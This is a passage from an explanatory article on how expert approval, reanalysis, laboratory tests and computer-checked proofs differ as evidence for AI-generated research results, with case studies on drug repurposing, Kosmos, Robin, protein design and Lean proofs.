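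There should be plenty of questions. Jessica Sacher, who hosted the interview with Penadés and Costa, remarked that other laboratories also have unpublished data. Since May 2026 Google DeepMind has invited individual researchers to register for access to the co-scientist, so laboratories could put their questions to it shortly before they publish. They would have to agree to report the failures, and to trust the company with unannounced results.

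## What does it establish when experts approve an AI's research results?

Scientists can run a rediscovery test only when they already know the answer. For a new question, they usually have to read the AI's output and judge its quality. Experts who approve a research idea are predicting how the work will turn out, and they did badly in the most careful study of such predictions. Experts who repeat an AI's analysis can catch mistakes in the calculation, but usually not in the data. A laboratory test or a computer-checked proof can settle some questions about a finished result without anyone's approval, but people still have to decide what the test or proof means.

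### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether ideas that experts like lead to good research. They took proposals from an earlier study, in which experts had rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. All the proposals were for new ways to prompt language models. The AI was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model.

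The researchers recruited 43 people with research experience and randomly gave each one an idea, without revealing whether it came from the AI (24 ideas) or a person (19). The participants spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Four or five experts then reviewed each project, also without knowing where the idea came from. The table shows average scores out of 10.

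| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Si and colleagues did not pick the highest-rated ideas for the experiments, so regression to the mean is not an obvious explanation.

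It is less clear that the AI's ideas ended up worse. Their final scores were lower on every measure, but when the researchers compared the 43 projects, the differences could have been due to chance. Most of the differences look significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. However, reviews of the same project aren't independent evidence about AI ideas, so comparing projects is safer.

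Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that one method barely improved on a simple alternative, and that another had been compared only with weak alternatives. Some of the AI's ideas were also too ambitious to carry out fully in three months. Reviewers were excited about one of these because native speakers of several languages would judge the output. The participant who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. In all, participants dropped the planned human evaluation from six of the AI's ideas, but excluding those six ideas did not change the result.

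In most cases, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI's ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting than its other ideas once the results were in. This is a weakness in the experts' judgement, so it may persist even if newer models propose better ideas. But the study covered only one kind of research, and experts may predict better in fields where they have seen many similar experiments succeed or fail.

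The second set of scores was also a matter of opinion, but the reviewers now had measurements to judge.

### Credit for the co-scientist's drugs

A laboratory can test an AI's idea directly, but if experts choose which ideas to test, the results also depend on their choice. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues asked Google's AI co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Experts chose five of its 30 proposals to test, and three were active against leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

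Three of the five drugs that the experts picked from the AI's list of 30 were active. This is a good result for the experts and the AI together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. If 18 of the 30 drugs were active, five picked at random would include three active ones on average, so the experts would have added nothing. If only six were active, five random picks would include one on average, and three or more only 4% of the time, so most of the credit would belong to the experts. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have to test some of the 25 rejected drugs. They would also need to test drugs that experts had chosen without the AI, since specialists might have found three active drugs anyway.

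The co-scientist deserves more of the credit for KIRA6, a compound that nobody had previously tested against this cancer. According to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026), the system proposed it without further human input. KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy cells. But one success doesn't show how often the system's proposals work.

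Unlike the leukaemia work, a study of liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, compared the AI's drug choices with a researcher's. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the researcher, Peltz, asked the co-scientist for three drug candidates and chose two himself, based on how prominent they were in the research literature. He tested all five on live human liver cells. His two showed no benefit, while two of the AI's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells to regenerate. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, the paper on the experiment, also reports that two of the three types of drug the AI recommended were active.

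With only five drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of the five work and the method of choosing them makes no difference, both will be among the AI's three 30% of the time. Peltz was also only one expert, and picking drugs that already appear often in the literature may not be the best an expert can do. Still, the same design with 50 drugs chosen by the AI and 50 by specialists would show whether the AI chooses better, without anyone having to rate ideas.

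### Checking the statements in an AI's report

Kosmos is an AI system that receives a data set and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and writes reports on what it found. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured its accuracy by asking expert scientists to mark 102 statements from three of the system's reports as supported or refuted. The experts could not see the code or papers behind a statement and had to reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They marked 79.4% of the statements as supported. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

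| Type of statement | Supported by the experts |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |

Having experts reproduce the results was a much better check than asking them whether a report looks convincing, because they had to redo some of the work. But they knew which answer they were trying to reproduce. An analyst who gets a different result at first may try another reasonable method and stop when the numbers match.

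The interpretations matter most to a reader because they explain what the data and the literature mean together, and experts rejected eight of the 19. With so few cases, the true rate of support could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. An expert's verdict is also harder to assess here. A scientist can recalculate an average, but whether a chemical change explains why an animal's brain survived an injury is partly a matter of judgement. An expert may reject an interpretation because it is wrong or because another seems more plausible.

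The overall figure of 79.4% is closer to the rate for data analysis because more than half of the statements were about data analysis. A report with fewer calculations and more interpretation would probably score lower.

The academic groups that worked with Kosmos also estimated that its findings from one full run would have taken them an average of 6.1 months. Mitchener and colleagues estimated 4.1 months, based on the number of papers Kosmos read and analyses it ran. Neither figure measures whether the findings are true, since a team can spend six months reaching a wrong conclusion.

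### Two analyses of the same data

In one project, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice. Researchers had activated certain brain cells in some of the mice, which cooled their bodies and protected their brains from injury. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, to save energy. The researchers had reached the same conclusion in work they had not yet published. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, Kosmos's estimates were almost identical to the researchers', with a correlation (R²) of 0.998.

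That number is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Kosmos and the researchers both calculated averages from the same measurements. The match shows that both did the arithmetic correctly. If someone had stored the samples from the cooled mice differently from the others, both analyses would have reported the resulting difference as an effect of cooling.

The data also recorded only how much of each chemical was present at one moment, so no analysis could show how fast the brains were making or using it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos therefore could not rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides instead of recycling old ones.

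A rough calculation shows how much more a new experiment adds. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 drugs, of which 10 work. The experiment detects 80% of the drugs that work and gives a false positive for 5% of those that don't, so on average it flags eight drugs that work and 4.5 that don't. About 64% of the flagged drugs work, compared with 10% of all the drugs tested.

If the false positives come from chance variation among the cells, a second analyst who studies the same data will find the same patterns and approve nearly all 12.5 drugs. The share of approved drugs that work stays at about 64%. If the laboratory instead repeats the experiment on new cells, it will flag about 6.4 of the effective drugs again and only 0.2 of the ineffective ones. About 97% of the drugs that pass twice work.

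A second analysis can still expose errors in the first. Robin, an AI system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, proposes drugs and analyses the results after people test them in the laboratory. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025, *Robin*) used the system to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In the first round they tested the five drugs Robin ranked highest, so its success there depended less on expert selection than the success of the leukaemia project did.

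In a later round, Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Robin's analysis of the experiment found that the drug increased this activity 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both analyses found that the drug helped, so they would count as agreeing if only their conclusions were compared, even though Robin's estimate was more than four times the human one.

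The data came from a machine that measures thousands of cells one at a time, and the analyst has to decide which readings come from single living cells and which come from debris. Ghareeb and colleagues note that scientists make these choices differently, and that Robin's results can vary between runs. Different choices might explain the gap, though this explanation isn't in the preprint, which gives Robin's figure in the main text and mentions the human one in passing. According to *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug*, the version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives a 1.89-fold increase, which is close to the human estimate.

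Robin can run 10 analyses and combine them to make its conclusions more stable. This reduces the effect of an odd choice in any one analysis, but all 10 use the same model and data, so errors in either can affect all 10. The analyses also can't show whether ripasudil would help a patient, because the experiment used cells in a dish.

### Data with the answer removed

Experts may also approve a finding because it comes with a good explanation. Language models are fluent enough to explain almost any pattern, including one produced by chance. A negative control tests for this by giving the AI data with no real pattern to find. For example, researchers can randomly shuffle survival outcomes among patients to break any link between survival and their genes. If the AI still reports that certain genes predict survival, it is finding patterns in noise.

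Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, used a randomised control of this kind to test an AI system that analyses biomedical data. The system proposed hypotheses about the blood cancer multiple myeloma. They report that it distinguished real signals from the randomised controls, and that its hypotheses held up in a separate group of patients. In the other three case studies, which included Alzheimer's disease and survival prediction, experts evaluated its findings.

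The two checks on the myeloma hypotheses detect different errors. Shuffling the data shows whether the AI invents findings, but it can't reveal a bias in the original data, because it removes the bias along with the real signal. If one hospital treated the sickest patients and also measured their genes with a different machine, the AI could find a strong but meaningless link between the measurements and survival. It would find no such link in the shuffled data, so it would pass the test. Testing the link in a separate group of patients is more likely to expose the error, unless the same bias affected their data too.

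Neither check depends on whether an expert finds the hypothesis plausible.

### AI and human reviewers

Experts also approve research by reviewing finished papers, and researchers have begun to compare these reviews with AI-written ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviewers.

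*Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) compares AI with experts in more detail, although the task was to appraise published papers rather than to decide which to publish. The researchers chose 24 papers relevant to whether a virus related to mouse mammary tumour virus causes breast cancer in women. Three experts answered questions about each paper without seeing the AI's answers. Four AI models, released by Google and OpenAI in 2025, answered the same questions.

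At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions. This standard is easy to meet, because at least two of three people choosing at random among three options will match 78% of the time, and with two options they always will. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.34. The researchers thought this figure understated how well the experts agreed, because one different answer among three lowers it a lot. The experts directly contradicted each other on only four of 336 questions, for instance when one said a paper supported a link with cancer and another said it refuted one.

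The researchers judged each AI model by adding its answers to the experts' answers and checking whether agreement in the group fell. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano did not lower agreement overall, and they raised it on the multiple-choice questions because they tended to choose the majority answer. Google's two Gemini models lowered agreement. They too readily accepted that a paper met the criteria for showing that a virus causes cancer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated papers more favourably than the experts did.

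GPT-5 therefore gave answers much like those of another expert, but this doesn't establish that its answers were right. An AI can more easily resemble another expert when the experts often disagree with each other. The researchers chose this virus partly because nobody knows whether it causes breast cancer, so they had no known answer to that question to check against. In one case, all three experts said a paper met a criterion and GPT-5 said it didn't. The researchers counted this among the model's most serious omissions, although they considered its reasoning valid and stricter than the experts'.

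The models did worst at appraising methods. They sometimes failed to comment on whether a study was large enough, and they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. This is consistent with the finding that AI reviews dwell on technical validity, because a reviewer can write at length about a paper's methods and still miss what is wrong with them.

The experts' written answers about methods also overlapped little, mostly because the experts noticed different things. This disagreement is useful, since three reviewers who each find a different flaw catch more than three who find the same one. The AI models' answers were more similar to one another than the experts' were, so a journal that replaced three human reviewers with three AI models might get more agreement but fewer distinct criticisms.

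### Proteins in the laboratory

A laboratory test can show whether a new protein attaches to its target without a reviewer's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI reported such tests of proteins that its GPT-6.2 model had helped to design. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), the company's research partner, Onava, tested 322 small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets, and 35 (10.9%) did. The number that attached ranged from 1 to 18 per target.

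The test showed that experts would have been wrong to think a language model could not do this at all, but also wrong about most of the 322 designs if they had thought all of them looked excellent.

But as with the leukaemia drugs, the 11% rate reflects the whole process, not just GPT-6.2's skill. The model designed the proteins' shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* says that specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences of chemical building blocks and to select candidates for testing.

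The success rate also depends on how strictly researchers filter the designs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 designs, of which 50 would bind. A laboratory that tests them all will report 5%. If software first narrows them to 200, including 40 that would bind, the laboratory will report 20% for the same model. OpenAI cites differences in filtering and in what counts as binding as reasons for caution about the higher rates reported for RFdiffusion, a specialised design program.

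The task matters as well. Infobae reports several other tests in which GPT-6.2 started from something that already worked.

| Task | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| New shapes for five targets | 35 of 322 (11%) |
| New sequences for known binders of the protein MDM2 | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| New sequences for known binders of the protein PD-1 | 8 of 59 (14%) |
| Changes to the binding loops of six small antibodies | 128 of 182 (70%) |

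Some scientists suspect that such results partly reproduce the model's training data, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI answers that for one new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. The dispute is about how well the model would handle an unfamiliar target, not whether these proteins bind, whereas an expert who approved a design could be wrong about both.

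OpenAI also ran tests entirely on computers. In one, an internal model succeeded on 18.9% of 200 design problems and a specialised model on 17.1%. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, explains that the team judged these designs by the proteins' predicted shapes. A success therefore means that one program's design passed a check based on another program's prediction, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test showing that the protein binds.

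Even the laboratory test shows only whether a protein attaches to its target. The protein may not change what the target does, and it may also attach to other things in the body. Kasanmascheff notes that researchers would still have to study the proteins' stability, selectivity and biological effects before using them in drug discovery.

### Proofs that no expert has read

Mathematicians can check results more thoroughly than biologists, because a computer can check every step of a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that equal spheres can't be stacked more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that 12 expert referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was right. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof,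 which took until 2014.

Many mathematicians now use a program called Lean to check proofs. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, far too long for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared full confidence in the proof.

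Nobody could have approved this proof by reading it, so confidence in it has to come from the checker, Lean. Programmers have written Lean's kernel separately in several languages, and Xataka reports that every kernel accepted the proof. Lean has had bugs, but a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Separately written programs often failed on the same tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though, which is a reason not to treat the versions as fully independent. Still, a kernel is small and does a precisely defined job, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than they can an AI model.

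Computers have also checked proofs that experts approved long ago. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. Dozens of AI agents produced it in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. These groups are the building blocks of a large family of mathematical structures, and the human proof that the list of them is complete fills about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem held. The experts had been right about the conclusion but had missed mistakes in the steps, so their approval was better evidence for the theorem than for any particular part of its proof.

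### What a proof checker leaves to people

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose a company asks an AI to prove that no safe design has a certain flaw, but a mistake in the formal definition of "safe design" makes it impossible to satisfy. The statement is then trivially true because no design meets the definition. The AI can prove it in a few lines, and Lean will accept the proof.

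Xataka lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any proof checked in Lean: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code runs, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Computers can mostly check the last three, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics. Checking the statement was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's shared library already contained a one-line definition that Alpöge had not written. Experts could approve that line with confidence even though they couldn't read the 17 million lines of proof.

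People also have to judge a proof's assumptions. Nine days after Alpöge's announcement, Axiom Math extended the result to two large classes of number systems. Inc. Russia reports that this work relies on three theorems from earlier papers, which the company entered into Lean as assumptions. The Lean check shows that the conclusions follow if those theorems are true. Specialists still have to check that the formal versions match the papers and that the papers are right, so the proof depends on ordinary expert approval for those three theorems.

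Definitions cause similar problems in large libraries. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes Axiom Math's translation of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,650 pages, into some 16 million lines of code. Each result builds on earlier definitions and theorems. If one definition differs subtly from what mathematicians intend, Lean may still accept every theorem that uses it, but those theorems will be about a different concept from the intended one.

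Experts sometimes disagree on the right definition. Physicists and mathematicians, for example, have no single accepted definition of a quantum field theory, the kind of theory that physicists use to describe elementary particles. *Formalization of QFT?*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, discusses a project to formalise quantum field theory. The researchers took a definition from a well-known book and proved in Lean that a simple example satisfies it. The post calls the proof standard but objects that the definition doesn't fit the theories that matter most in fundamental physics, and argues that progress probably requires a different one.
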